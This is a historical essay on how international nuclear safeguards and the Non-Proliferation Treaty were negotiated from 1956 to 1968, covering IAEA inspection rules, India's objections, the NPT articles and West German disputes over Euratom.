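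Under Article XII, inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who must inform the Board of Governors, the Agency's executive body. If the Board confirms the violation, it reports the state to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Agency can also withdraw its assistance and suspend the offender. The permanent members of the Security Council keep the veto that Baruch had tried to abolish.

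Thailand, evidently at American prompting, proposed the clause in Article III that lets a state invite inspectors to any of its own activities. Some delegates thought it naive because they believed no sensible government would impose safeguards on itself. The drafting committee, meeting late at night, did not bother to write a rule for recovering the cost of these inspections. Fourteen years later the clause helped provide the legal basis for inspections under the NPT.

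### India's case against safeguards

Several developing countries compared the safeguards articles to a new colonialism, and India made the most detailed case. Its delegate was the physicist Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme and had presided over a large United Nations conference on atomic energy the year before.

India first opposed safeguards on natural uranium, because a country that mined its own could run reactors without inspectors, while a country that imported it would have to admit them. India also objected to the rule that safeguards should follow the material through each later stage. If uranium from the Agency produced plutonium, and that plutonium fuelled a second reactor which produced more, inspectors would have the right to check every generation of material. A country that sought the Agency's help once, to get started, might be inspected indefinitely.

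Bhabha objected most sharply to the provision on depositing plutonium. The draft let the Agency demand custody of any plutonium that a state had separated from used fuel and did not need for reactors it was operating or building. The United States saw this as a protection against stockpiling. Bhabha replied that it would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the Board, dominate any country that accepted help. India was planning a long programme in which plutonium from its first reactors would fuel later ones, so a rule that counted only reactors already operating or under construction could have put that future fuel in the Agency's custody.

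The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise. Under the final text, the state itself specifies the research and reactors for which it needs plutonium, and it may keep that amount under inspection. It must deposit any excess with the Agency on demand, but the Agency must return the material promptly when the state asks for it for the same peaceful uses. The Agency could therefore prevent idle stockpiles, but it lost the power to decide what a country's programme required. The Agency never built a facility to store such deposits.

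India also won a smaller concession, wording that limits inspectors' rights to what is "relevant to the project or arrangement". India failed to get natural uranium exempted or to have the whole subject postponed until the Agency began dealing with individual states. France supported India on natural uranium, partly because it resented American efforts to keep France from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union, which had asked for inspectors the previous October, now generally tried to limit the Agency's powers and budget.

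India's complaint about unequal status was sound. The countries that wrote the rules already had uranium, reactors or bombs, and the Statute did not require any of them to let inspectors into the plants they had built for themselves. India also had practical reasons to complain. It planned to use natural uranium in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada was supplying, and every restriction Bhabha removed left more of that programme outside foreign control. India would have sought the same amendments whether it wanted fairness or wanted to keep its options open, so the debate alone can't show which mattered more.

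### Seats on the Board

The Board was worth fighting over because the Statute gave it nearly all the power. The Board writes the safeguards rules, approves agreements, appoints inspectors and judges whether a state has complied. The General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, can reject a budget but cannot rewrite it.

All eight original drafters wanted permanent seats. They considered giving each state votes in proportion to its contributions, but their experts could not work out how to value uranium against technical help. India then proposed a formula that divided the world into eight regions.

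Five of the 23 seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors went to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, which everyone took to mean the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Five more went to the most advanced state in each region not represented by the first five: Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia. Four uranium producers shared two seats, with Belgium alternating with Portugal and Czechoslovakia with Poland. One seat rotated among the Nordic countries, and the General Conference elected the other ten members.

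The formula does not mention peaceful technology, so, as Fischer notes, a state could in theory qualify for a seat with a purely military programme. Some governments received lasting seats on the Board in return for accepting the Statute. India got one after warning against domination by the Board, and South Africa and Australia got theirs because of their uranium. A small country that wanted help but had neither mines nor reactors could get a seat only by election.

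### A bank without deposits

The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235 to the Agency and offered to match whatever others gave by July 1960. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. The Soviet pledge was about the amount of uranium-235 in the Hiroshima bomb, but the material was too weakly enriched for weapons. Meanwhile, the American stockpile passed 18,000 warheads by 1960. The arms race would have continued unchanged even if all the pledged uranium had reached Vienna. Only tiny quantities did, and the Agency never built a vault or hired a guard.

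The Agency did not become much of a broker either, because states found it simpler to deal with each other directly. The US Congress had loosened its secrecy law in 1954, and by the end of 1959 the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Many members of Congress preferred these bilateral deals because American officials could choose the customers and have American inspectors check them, whereas an international agency would have to serve any member, including Soviet allies. In 1958 the United States also bypassed the Agency in Western Europe, the largest market, by accepting Euratom's own inspectors in place of the Agency's.

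The Agency's first Director General, the American congressman Sterling Cole, protested against these deals but failed to stop them. His Board gave him little help. Soviet delegates resented having an American in charge, and Cold War disputes affected nearly every item of business. The Board held 84 meetings in its first nine months. It spent 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for the safeguards division, although the General Conference had already approved the division.

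### Japan's uranium and the first rules

Japan was the Agency's first customer, and its purchase gave the inspectors work. In 1958 it asked the Agency for three tonnes of natural uranium for JRR-3, a research reactor that Japanese firms were building. Canada supplied the metal through the Agency, and Japan accepted safeguards on it in a 1959 agreement. No general rules existed, so the Board had to write terms for this one sale. Japan's government badly wanted nuclear power, even though the country had suffered the atomic bombings and the fallout from the Bravo test.

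In January 1961 the Board adopted general rules, known as INFCIRC/26, over the opposition of the Soviet Union, India and others. They covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, which meant research reactors and small power plants. Larger power stations, reprocessing plants and fuel factories had no rules yet. The limit made political sense because few states outside the nuclear powers had anything bigger, but it left out the plants with the most material to divert.

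The Board extended the rules to large reactors in 1964 and replaced them in 1965 with a revised system, INFCIRC/66. It extended this system to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to plants that convert uranium and make fuel in 1968. Under the system, a state submits the design of each covered plant, keeps records of all nuclear material, sends regular reports, and admits inspectors to check the reports against what they find at the plant.

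INFCIRC/66 ties the number of visits to the amount of material and its value for a bomb. It does so with a unit called the effective kilogram. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For enriched uranium, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

effective kilograms = weight × (fraction of uranium-235)²

100 kg of uranium enriched to 3 per cent counts as 0.09 effective kilograms (100 × 0.03²). The same weight enriched to 90 per cent counts as 81, which is 900 times as much for an enrichment only 30 times as high. Natural uranium counts at one ten-thousandth of its weight, so three tonnes count as 0.3 effective kilograms.

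The number of routine inspections at a reactor depended on the largest of three quantities, measured in effective kilograms: the material on site, the amount passing through in a year, or the plutonium the reactor could make in a year. A reactor with up to one effective kilogram had no routine inspections. One with between one and five had at most one a year, and the maximum rose by one for each further five kilograms, to twelve a year at 60. Above 60, inspectors had access at all times. A small reactor that could produce 3 kg of plutonium a year would therefore receive at most one routine visit a year. This was a light burden on its operators, but it also gave a state that wanted to remove fuel most of the year to do so before an inspector returned.

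### The Soviet turn and the Yankee reactor

In 1963 the Soviet Union dropped its opposition and backed extending safeguards to large reactors. Fischer links this change to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, after which Washington and Moscow looked for common ground on arms control. They signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere in August 1963. France had tested a bomb in 1960, China was close to having its own, and both governments now wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. From then on their delegates largely kept Cold War speeches out of the Agency's meetings.

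Soviet leaders may have wanted safeguards because they feared that more countries would get nuclear weapons, and they could agree easily because safeguards demanded little of them. Stalin had refused inspection of Soviet territory in the 1940s, but nobody was seriously proposing that Agency inspectors visit the Soviet Union or Eastern Europe. The countries likely to build large reactors under Agency rules were elsewhere, and Moscow worried about some of them, above all West Germany.

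By 1968 the Soviet Union had nuclear aid agreements with 26 countries. It required recipients to promise peaceful use and to return the used fuel, which contained plutonium, but it did not ask for inspections.

The United States accepted inspectors at home on a small scale. In 1962 it let the Agency practise inspections at four of its minor reactors. In 1964 it placed the Yankee power station at Rowe, Massachusetts, under Agency safeguards. Yankee was a working commercial plant producing about 175 megawatts of electricity, so inspectors could test the new rules for large reactors there. American officials could also tell other governments that a private utility was being inspected and had lost no business as a result. Britain later offered its Bradwell power station for inspection.

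These offers only partly answered the charge of unequal treatment. Yankee's owners kept the same records and accepted the same visits as an operator in Japan, but the inspections did not limit the United States' ability to make weapons, because the government's military reactors elsewhere made all the plutonium it wanted. For the same reason, an inspector at Yankee could not learn whether the United States was making bombs.

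### Why inspectors saw only part of a country's industry

Safeguards in these years were conditions attached to a particular reactor or shipment of fuel, and they applied to that item and whatever it produced. Many American agreements provided that the Agency would eventually take over the inspections, and Japan and the United States made the first such transfer in 1963. After that, safeguards usually began when the two parties to a bilateral deal requested them. Some governments preferred to present their request as a free decision, but Fischer writes that in practice the supplier had required it.

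A small delivery of nuclear material could bring a whole reactor under safeguards, as happened in Pakistan. The country's first power reactor, near Karachi, ran on natural uranium and needed a few rods of enriched uranium to boost it. Pakistan obtained the rods from American stocks through the Agency in 1968, and the accompanying agreement placed both the rods and the reactor under safeguards. The agreement would not have existed if Pakistan had been able to make the rods itself.

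A state could therefore have an inspected reactor and an uninspected one close together. If it mined its own uranium and built its own plant, it did not have to report either to the Agency, and it could use that plant to make a bomb without breaking any safeguards agreement.

Suppliers that wanted wider safeguards risked losing the sale. Canada insisted on safeguards in talks to sell uranium to France, and the talks failed. In 1963 South Africa sold France uranium equal to two thirds of French annual production, without safeguards and at a third of the price Canada had quoted. One supplier could not impose inspection while another was willing to sell without it. That required either a common rule for all suppliers or an obligation on buyers to accept inspection, and neither existed until the NPT.

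### Whether promotion spread the bomb

Critics said from the beginning that the Agency had two contradictory jobs. Leonard Beaton, a British writer on strategy, remarked in 1966 that "only a social psychologist" could explain why the owners of such terrible weapons had tried to spread the industry needed to make them. The physicist Götz Neuneck (2017) still describes its mandate as contradictory from the start. American officials had seen the difficulty in 1956 while preparing for the Statute conference. A task force estimated that watching one medium-sized chemical plant would take 40 full-time inspectors. Officials also considered mixing a strong source of radiation into nuclear material so that instruments could track it, but this proved impracticable. Some officials doubted whether the United States should support power reactors abroad without effective safeguards.

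The critics could point to real transfers of knowledge and material. In August 1955 some 1,500 delegates attended the United Nations conference in Geneva, where Bhabha presided. Governments competed there to release their secrets, and France published the method of reprocessing. After that, only enrichment and how to build the bomb remained secret. American experts later helped thirteen European countries design and build a joint reprocessing plant in Belgium. The United States supplied a South African research reactor with weapons-grade fuel, enriched to 90 per cent. Commercial and political rivalry sped up these transfers. Senator John Pastore told Congress that if the Soviet Union were first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle".

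In 1956 John Hall, who directed international work at the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether to abandon the policy but decided against it, arguing that other suppliers would fill the gap and care less about diversion. Fischer defends Atoms for Peace on similar grounds. He argues that the history of science suggested governments could slow the spread of the technology but not stop it, and that no country except the United States wanted to lead in attaching controls to it. There was already good evidence in 1953 that governments could not stop the spread. The Soviet Union and Britain had both exploded bombs and were starting on power stations. Norway and the Netherlands, which had played no part in the Manhattan Project, had been running a joint reactor since 1951 and had shown that they could make plutonium.

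Fischer's second argument is that security concerns, far more than technical ability, determined who built the bomb. In 1997 he estimated that 40 to 50 states could make a simple nuclear device, but only a handful had. The most direct help any country gave to a new weapon programme in these years also had little to do with the Agency. After the failed invasion of Egypt in 1956, the French government pressed ahead with its own bomb and agreed to provide Israel with a reactor and reprocessing technology, knowing they could be used to make weapons.

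This defence is convincing on whether the technology would have spread, but much weaker on how fast. Slower spread would have helped, since each year of delay gave governments more time to write rules. Reprocessing was a poor choice of technology to publish, because the Agency had no rules for reactors until six years later and none for reprocessing plants until eleven years later. Fischer's figure of 40 to 50 capable states does not settle the matter in favour of promotion either, because training and reactors from abroad had helped some of those states become capable.

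But promotion did give governments a reason to let inspectors in. A country that wanted American fuel had to accept checks it would almost certainly have refused otherwise, so Japan and others became used to foreign inspectors before any treaty required them. This worked only where the supplier insisted on inspections. Canada supplied India's CIRUS reactor, and the United States supplied its heavy water, with only a promise of peaceful use and no inspections. India used plutonium from that reactor in the device it exploded in 1974.

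## The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1958 to 1968

The IAEA's Statute did not stop a member from building a bomb, and no treaty stopped a nuclear power from giving one to an ally. In the late 1950s, experts concerned about the spread of nuclear weapons worried mostly about nuclear powers giving them to allies. The United States was stationing nuclear artillery and bombs in Western Europe under an arrangement called dual key. American troops kept the warheads, the ally owned the gun or aircraft, and both governments had to agree before anyone fired. In practice, American control could become weak. *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the treaty's history, describes a congressional investigation that found German aircraft fuelled and already loaded with American nuclear weapons. In 1958 Congress also let the government share weapon materials, parts and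 designs with allies that had made substantial progress towards a bomb themselves, which at first meant only Britain.

### The Irish resolutions

In October 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the United Nations General Assembly to set up a committee to study the danger of nuclear weapons spreading. He offered to add an appeal to the nuclear powers not to give nuclear weapons to other states while disarmament talks continued. No NATO government would support him. In an early vote, 37 states voted in favour and 44 abstained, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan, and Aiken withdrew the text.

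Aiken tried again in each of the next three years. He expected states that lost faith in collective action to arm themselves, and each new arsenal to give its neighbours a reason to want one. He pointed out that countries without the bomb were building power reactors, which produce plutonium, and that their governments would find it harder to resist calls at home to build a bomb. He compared a small state that suddenly acquired nuclear missiles to someone pushing a gun through a neighbour's window. He thought the state's neighbours might treat it as an act of war, and a great power might strike to remove the threat. Much of his argument came from American studies of the time, which warned that one small nuclear state could set off a war between two large ones.

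The large powers objected to different parts of Aiken's drafts. In 1959 the Soviet Union complained that the text would let the United States put nuclear weapons in Europe as long as it kept control of them. France, which was building its own bomb and helping Israel, replied that the real problem was manufacture. In 1960 Aiken asked the nuclear powers not to give up control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them. The United States objected that this would interfere with its help to Britain and its plans for NATO. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that contained the core of the later treaty. It called for an agreement under which nuclear powers would not hand over control of weapons or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire them.

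Aiken did not think that states without the bomb should ask for anything in return for forgoing it. He argued that having fewer nuclear powers would make these states safer and would make disarmament easier later. He described the Soviet-American confrontation as a dangerous but familiar one that the world had managed to live with. Few governments accepted his argument in the negotiations, and by 1968 the treaty contained three articles compensating states without the bomb.

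### Cuba and the inspections nobody agreed on

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for several days both governments prepared for war while they bargained. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Aiken's resolution would not have forbidden the deployment, because the Soviet Union had kept control of its warheads.

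According to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, Kennedy proposed talks on non-proliferation after the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev agreed at once. But the two governments did not negotiate seriously on such a treaty for another four years. They first returned to a ban on nuclear tests, which would also have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because few generals would rely on an untested plutonium bomb.

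The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing from 1958 to 1961 while they discussed a permanent ban. Bailey and colleagues point out that verification was the main obstacle throughout. An atmospheric test releases fallout that other countries can detect from far away, but an underground test may leave little except a tremor, which the instruments of the time could not always distinguish from a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send teams to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for about seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

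A state could have cheated under either number of inspections. Suppose instruments recorded 70 unexplained tremors in a year, and one was a secret test. Seven random inspections would have a 1 in 10 chance of finding it, and three would have about a 1 in 23 chance. Inspectors could improve these odds by picking the most suspicious tremors, and a state that tested repeatedly would be more likely to be caught. The underlying dispute was over access. Soviet leaders regarded foreign teams on their territory as spies, while American officials had to persuade the Senate that the Soviet Union could not cheat.

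Neither government would accept the other's terms for inspections, so they agreed on a treaty that didn't need inspectors. The treaty, which they signed with Britain in August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, and the arms race continued through them.

### The count of future nuclear powers

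In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four at the time, and China became the fifth when it tested a bomb in October 1964. A 1966 Soviet Foreign Ministry paper named ten more countries that could soon begin production: India, Canada, Italy, Japan, Belgium, Sweden, the Netherlands, Israel, Czechoslovakia and, "especially dangerously", West Germany. The list is from *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), an account by one of the Soviet negotiators. Both forecasts described what states could do if nothing changed, and they turned out far too high.

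After the Chinese test, American officials had to decide whether they opposed every new nuclear power or only hostile ones. Some thought India and Japan might reasonably want a bomb with China next door. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, wrote in his memoirs that he had questioned whether such countries could give up nuclear weapons for good and depend entirely on American protection. President Lyndon Johnson gave the question to a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy Secretary of Defense. In January 1965 the committee unanimously advised him to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to any country, including friendly ones, and to seek a treaty. Johnson kept the report secret and did not adopt it at once, partly because its advice conflicted with his government's plans for NATO.

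### A nuclear fleet for NATO

The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in 1957 showed that its rockets could reach American cities. West European governments began to doubt that the United States would risk those cities to defend theirs, and several considered acquiring nuclear weapons of their own. In December 1960 the American government proposed a shared nuclear fleet, later called the multilateral force, which would begin with five submarines carrying Polaris missiles. NATO would have the vessels, but coded locks on the weapons would leave the decision to fire with the American president. Supporters of the plan hoped that a share in the alliance's missiles would satisfy West Germany, which might otherwise want its own.

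Only West Germany was keen on the fleet. Its defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, regarded nuclear weapons as the decisive mark of a sovereign state. The Pentagon thought the fleet unnecessary and preferred to consult allies on nuclear planning. Kennedy supported the fleet in public, but one admiral recalled that he did so only as an offer the allies could take up.

Soviet diplomats said that mixed crews would put West German sailors next to nuclear missiles less than twenty years after the Second World War ended. Selezneva estimates that the dispute delayed the treaty by almost three years. The Soviet Union could take a strict line more easily than the United States because it had nothing to lose from a ban on sharing. It also stationed nuclear weapons on its allies' territory, but had never let those allies handle the weapons or take part in the planning. The Americans had to negotiate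 with Moscow and their own allies at the same time.

### "To any recipient whatsoever"

By mid-1966 Rusk had come to support a treaty. On 22 and 24 September he met Andrei Gromyko, now the Soviet Foreign Minister, and they agreed on an outline. The treaty would prevent a group of states from receiving nuclear weapons or control over them, but would not affect existing alliance arrangements or joint planning. A small working group then worked out the wording, usually in the New York hotel room of William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency.

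Their first text banned transfers through a military alliance or group of states. Johnson rejected it at Camp David on 1 and 2 October. He did not want the fleet, but he would not sign a sentence that seemed aimed at NATO, or tell allies that their concerns did not matter. The Americans offered wording that banned only transfers to individual states. The Soviet side refused because this wording could still allow a joint fleet.

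Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, found wording that both sides could accept. Nuclear powers would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", a phrase that covers a NATO fleet without naming it. The two delegations settled Articles I and II in December 1966, and the wording did not change again. West Germany's new foreign minister, Willy Brandt, made agreement easier. He told the American ambassador that month that his country did not want nuclear weapons, and he thought the idea of a European force unrealistic.

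The Americans then wrote down what they believed the articles did not prohibit. In their reading, the ban covered warheads but not the missiles or aircraft that carry them. It allowed allies to plan together and the United States to keep weapons in Europe under its own control. If war came, the treaty would no longer apply. A future European federation could inherit the British or French arsenal. Foster's delegation gave the Soviet side this list in April 1967 and explained that the Senate would not approve the treaty if Moscow objected. The Soviet delegation answered that it was not bound by a one-sided interpretation, then kept quiet.

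Both governments could claim success. Timerbaev thinks the United States moved further, because it abandoned the fleet and had to win over West Germany. The Soviet Union accepted dual key, which it had attacked for a decade, but since 2014 Russia has argued that NATO's arrangements violate the treaty.

### Who promises what

The superpowers brought their drafts to the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which they chaired jointly and which worked by consensus. Besides their allies, it had eight non-aligned members: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The first joint draft, of August 1967, contained the bans and one paragraph on peaceful nuclear energy, but no binding commitment on disarmament. Other governments spent the next ten months asking what they would get in return.

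| Article | Who promises | What they promise | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states to get them | Inspectors do not follow their warheads, so other states depend on their own intelligence |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them | Under Article III, inspectors check the nuclear material |
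| IV | All parties | To help one another with peaceful nuclear technology | Exports are often visible, but the text sets no amount |
| VI | All parties | To negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament | Others can see whether talks take place, but the text sets no deadline or result |
| X | Any party that leaves | To give three months' notice and its reasons | The notice is plain to see, but the departing state judges its own reasons |

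Only the non-nuclear-weapon states made a promise that inspectors can check. They had to keep it from the day they joined, while the nuclear-weapon states left their part to later negotiations. Neither superpower would agree to go first in 1946, but the non-nuclear-weapon states did in 1968, when most of them had no weapons to give up.

In the case that mattered most at the time, a NATO nuclear fleet with German sailors on board, Article I is easier to monitor than the table suggests, because nobody could have hidden such a fleet. A secret transfer of weapon designs would be harder to detect.

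Article II is also unclear in places. The first Soviet draft banned even preparations to make a bomb. Sweden, which had done weapons research until the early 1960s, resisted this ban. Its delegate, Alva Myrdal, argued that a state could carry out research, collect fissile material and perhaps even build a plant before it took any political decision to make weapons, and that clear evidence would appear only in the later steps. The final text bans manufacture without defining it. It also does not forbid a non-nuclear-weapon state from helping another country build a bomb. Timerbaev attributes this omission to poor foresight, though Norway, a non-nuclear-weapon state, had already supplied heavy water to Israel. Most parties now treat such help as implicitly banned.

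Brazil and India wanted to keep the right to make nuclear explosives for peaceful work such as digging canals. No delegation could show how such a device differed from a bomb, so the treaty bans both. In return, Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful explosions at a low price that excluded research costs. No state ever officially asked for the service. The United States ended its own programme in 1973, having found no economic use for such explosions.

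### The right to nuclear technology

Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, argued most plainly that states should get something in return for joining. They would forgo experiments they might otherwise have carried out, and he thought it only just that they should receive the scientific benefits from states that did carry them out. He wanted this help to be a legal duty. Italy went further and proposed that the nuclear powers regularly hand over fissile material.

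Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the ransom for signatures was getting out of hand. The sponsors gave way in part. Article IV refers to an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and the "fullest possible" exchange of equipment, materials and information, with special regard for developing countries, but it does not oblige any particular country to sell any particular thing. Non-nuclear-weapon states must exercise the right in conformity with the bans in Articles I and II. The drafters put that condition only in the paragraph about the right, not in the one about exchange, and some developing countries later argued that suppliers therefore could not withhold technology on proliferation grounds. Suppliers answered, more sensibly, that this reading would defeat the treaty's purpose.

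The larger gap is that Article IV does not say whether peaceful use includes enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. A state can therefore claim the right to build plants that bring it close to a bomb, admit inspectors, and then leave the treaty on three months' notice. *International Nuclear Controls* attributes both this right and the easy exit to a shift in the late 1960s, when negotiators began to care more about the superpowers' arsenals than about new nuclear states. That fits the history of Article IV, but the exit clause predates the shift. Timerbaev traces it to the 1963 test ban, which the Americans wanted to be able to leave if China acquired the bomb, so that they could resume testing. They put a similar clause in their first draft of the non-proliferation treaty in August 1965. The added duty to notify the Security Council made leaving slightly harder, and Brazil and Romania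 opposed it.

### Disarmament without a date

The first American and Soviet drafts mentioned disarmament only in their preambles, which are not legally binding. In 1966 the United Arab Republic asked for a separate article on it, and the eight non-aligned members jointly said that concrete steps towards disarmament should be part of the treaty or accompany it. Mexico's draft of September 1967 listed such steps, including a ban on using nuclear weapons and the destruction of existing stocks.

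In January 1968 the superpowers accepted Mexico's framework but deleted the list of specific measures, saying that arguing over them could wreck the treaty. A Romanian envoy who discussed the draft with American officials attributed the deletion to the two powers' inability to agree on which measures to list. Sweden won two additions, so the text refers to ending the arms race "at an early date" and to *nuclear* disarmament. Romania asked for concrete measures within five years, but the Soviet Union rejected this at a Warsaw Pact meeting in March. In May a Soviet delegate suggested stronger wording of his own to the Americans, but dropped it when they objected.

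The non-aligned states got a legal obligation that the sponsors had not offered, and later a conference every five years where they could complain about how it was being met. On the day the treaty opened for signature, the two superpowers announced talks on limiting missiles, which led to agreements in 1972. But the obligation is only to negotiate, and a government can negotiate for decades while it builds more warheads. The superpowers would not have signed a promise with numbers and dates, which would have been much easier to check.

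### Twenty-five years

Both superpowers wanted a permanent treaty, and pressure for a time limit came mainly from rich states outside the non-aligned group. Italy first suggested that countries without the bomb renounce it only for a fixed period, to press the nuclear powers to disarm. In 1967 it proposed a treaty that would renew automatically but let any state leave at the end of a term. Brandt wrote to Rusk suggesting five-year terms. Switzerland argued that a permanent promise was unreasonable because nobody could foresee how nuclear technology would develop.

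Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, had recognised in 1966 that a term of five or ten years would be easier to accept for governments that did not want to renounce the bomb for ever. The sponsors thought such a short term would leave everyone preparing for its end, and in January 1968 they settled on 25 years. Article X provides for a conference at that point to decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not choose to let the treaty lapse, so a state that disliked the result would still have to use the exit clause and claim that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, so the limit gave them one occasion to bargain.

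### Guarantees that added no commitment

A country that renounced the bomb might one day face a neighbour that had it. Non-aligned states wanted nuclear powers to promise not to attack them with nuclear weapons, and to help them if someone else did.

The Soviet Premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed the first kind of promise for states that had no nuclear weapons on their soil, and non-aligned governments liked the idea. The United States refused because the promise would not have covered allies such as West Germany, where American warheads were based. In December 1967 Foster offered a promise that would not apply to a state attacking with a nuclear power's assistance, which left open the option of using nuclear weapons in a European war. The Soviet Union refused that version, and the treaty contains neither promise.

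The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain offered a Security Council resolution and matching declarations on help against nuclear attack. Under these, they would bring a nuclear attack, or the threat of one, to the Council and seek assistance for the victim if it had joined the treaty or made an equivalent binding promise. According to an internal American history, which the U.S. Department of State (2018) declassified, instructions to the American delegation said that the texts "would create no new security commitments". When a British diplomat asked whether the aim was to imply possible military action without committing anyone to it, Foster said yes. The Council adopted the resolution in June 1968. Any permanent member could still veto action, even if it had made the attack itself.

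### The vote and the states that stayed out

The treaty's sponsors wanted signatures before a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in August 1968, where opponents might organise, and the Americans wanted the Senate to act before the election campaign. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly approved the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. The abstainers included India, France, Brazil, Argentina, Algeria and Spain.

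The treaty opened for signature in Moscow, Washington and London on 1 July. The three host governments and about sixty others signed that day. West Germany, Italy, Japan and Switzerland did not, so several of the states that the superpowers most wanted to bind were missing. The treaty would enter into force once the three hosts and forty other states had ratified it. Italy had asked for eighty ratifications, including those of the ten countries with the most nuclear power capacity. American officials refused because that would have let a few reluctant governments, India and Israel among them, block the treaty for everyone else.

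India had supported a treaty in principle and had once been the leading advocate of security guarantees. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, told the American ambassador that the treaty left China free to build more weapons, gave India no assurance of support against them, and denied India some nuclear technology. An Indian diplomat at the United Nations said that events in Vietnam and the Middle East had shown that such assurances were worthless.

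American officials conceded part of this. They told the Indian government that absolute security against China was unattainable, even with an Indian bomb, and that the treaty was a step towards disarmament. The American ambassador, Chester Bowles, suggested that India might sign and declare that it would withdraw if the nuclear powers did not meet its demands within a reasonable time. The US government rejected the idea because it feared that other states would copy it. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi saw no advantage for India in the treaty. On 18 April 1968 a cabinet committee decided against signing it in its existing form.

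The American embassy overstated the case when it reported that India's decision rested entirely on domestic politics. Indian opinion was strongly against the treaty, and Sarabhai privately told an American scientist that he had no personal objection but could not easily support it when others opposed it. But the public had reasons for its view, and the U.S. Department of State history shows that the guarantee on offer contained nothing India could rely on against China.

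France and China faced much less demanding terms. Both had tested before 1967, so they could have joined as nuclear-weapon states and kept their arsenals. According to Timerbaev, they stayed out mainly because they saw the treaty as a way for Washington and Moscow to manage everyone else's nuclear affairs. China's government also treated it as proof that the Soviet Union was conspiring with the United States. France told the General Assembly that it would behave exactly as if it had signed. Both joined in 1992. India could not join as a nuclear-weapon state, because the cut-off date of 1 January 1967 had already passed when the superpowers published their definition that August. It could join only by renouncing nuclear weapons while China kept its own.

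## West Germany, Euratom and the price of accepting inspectors

Article III of the NPT requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards. In *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006), George Bunn calls it the most difficult issue of the negotiation. Bunn was the chief lawyer of the American arms control agency and helped draft Article III.

The superpowers agreed fairly soon that states without nuclear weapons should admit inspectors, but they took much longer to agree on who should inspect Western Europe. Euratom, whose members were Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany, had its own inspectors and legally owned the fissile material in its members' civil plants. Four of its facilities were closed even to officials of the host country unless Euratom consented.

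The first American draft of the treaty, in August 1965, left open whether the IAEA or Euratom would inspect. It called only for parties to cooperate in applying IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", and "equivalent" meant Euratom's. The first Soviet draft, a month later, did not mention safeguards. By November 1966 both governments wanted to require non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection, but only the Soviet text specified an inspector, the IAEA.

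### Why Bonn and Rome objected

Euratom's inspectors came from its own six members, but the IAEA recruits its inspectors from all its member states, so some inspectors at a West German plant might be Soviet citizens. According to Timerbaev, Francis Perrin, who headed the French atomic energy commission, gave the same reason in 1964 for opposing IAEA safeguards.

West German firms were also starting to sell reactors abroad, and they feared that inspectors would expose their commercial secrets. Their American and British competitors had no duty to admit inspectors.

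The West German and Italian governments also worried about Euratom's future. If IAEA inspectors took over in the five members without nuclear weapons, Euratom would have only France left to inspect, and France might get rid of inspectors altogether. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, told American officials in September 1967 that investors might then prefer to build nuclear plants in France. The Americans doubted this. Keeping both sets of inspectors would have preserved Euratom, but Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called "double controls" unacceptable discrimination.

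Some politicians did not want to give up the option of building a bomb. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, but a promise to the Soviet Union, under inspection, went much further. Bunn writes that one of the West German and Italian doubts was whether to permanently renounce the right to acquire nuclear weapons. In February 1967 Swidbert Schnippenkötter, West Germany's disarmament negotiator, told officials in Bonn that the best outcome was a treaty with no article on safeguards. That October the science minister and the top official at the defence ministry reportedly advised Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger to block the treaty. Brandt persuaded him to take a more moderate position.

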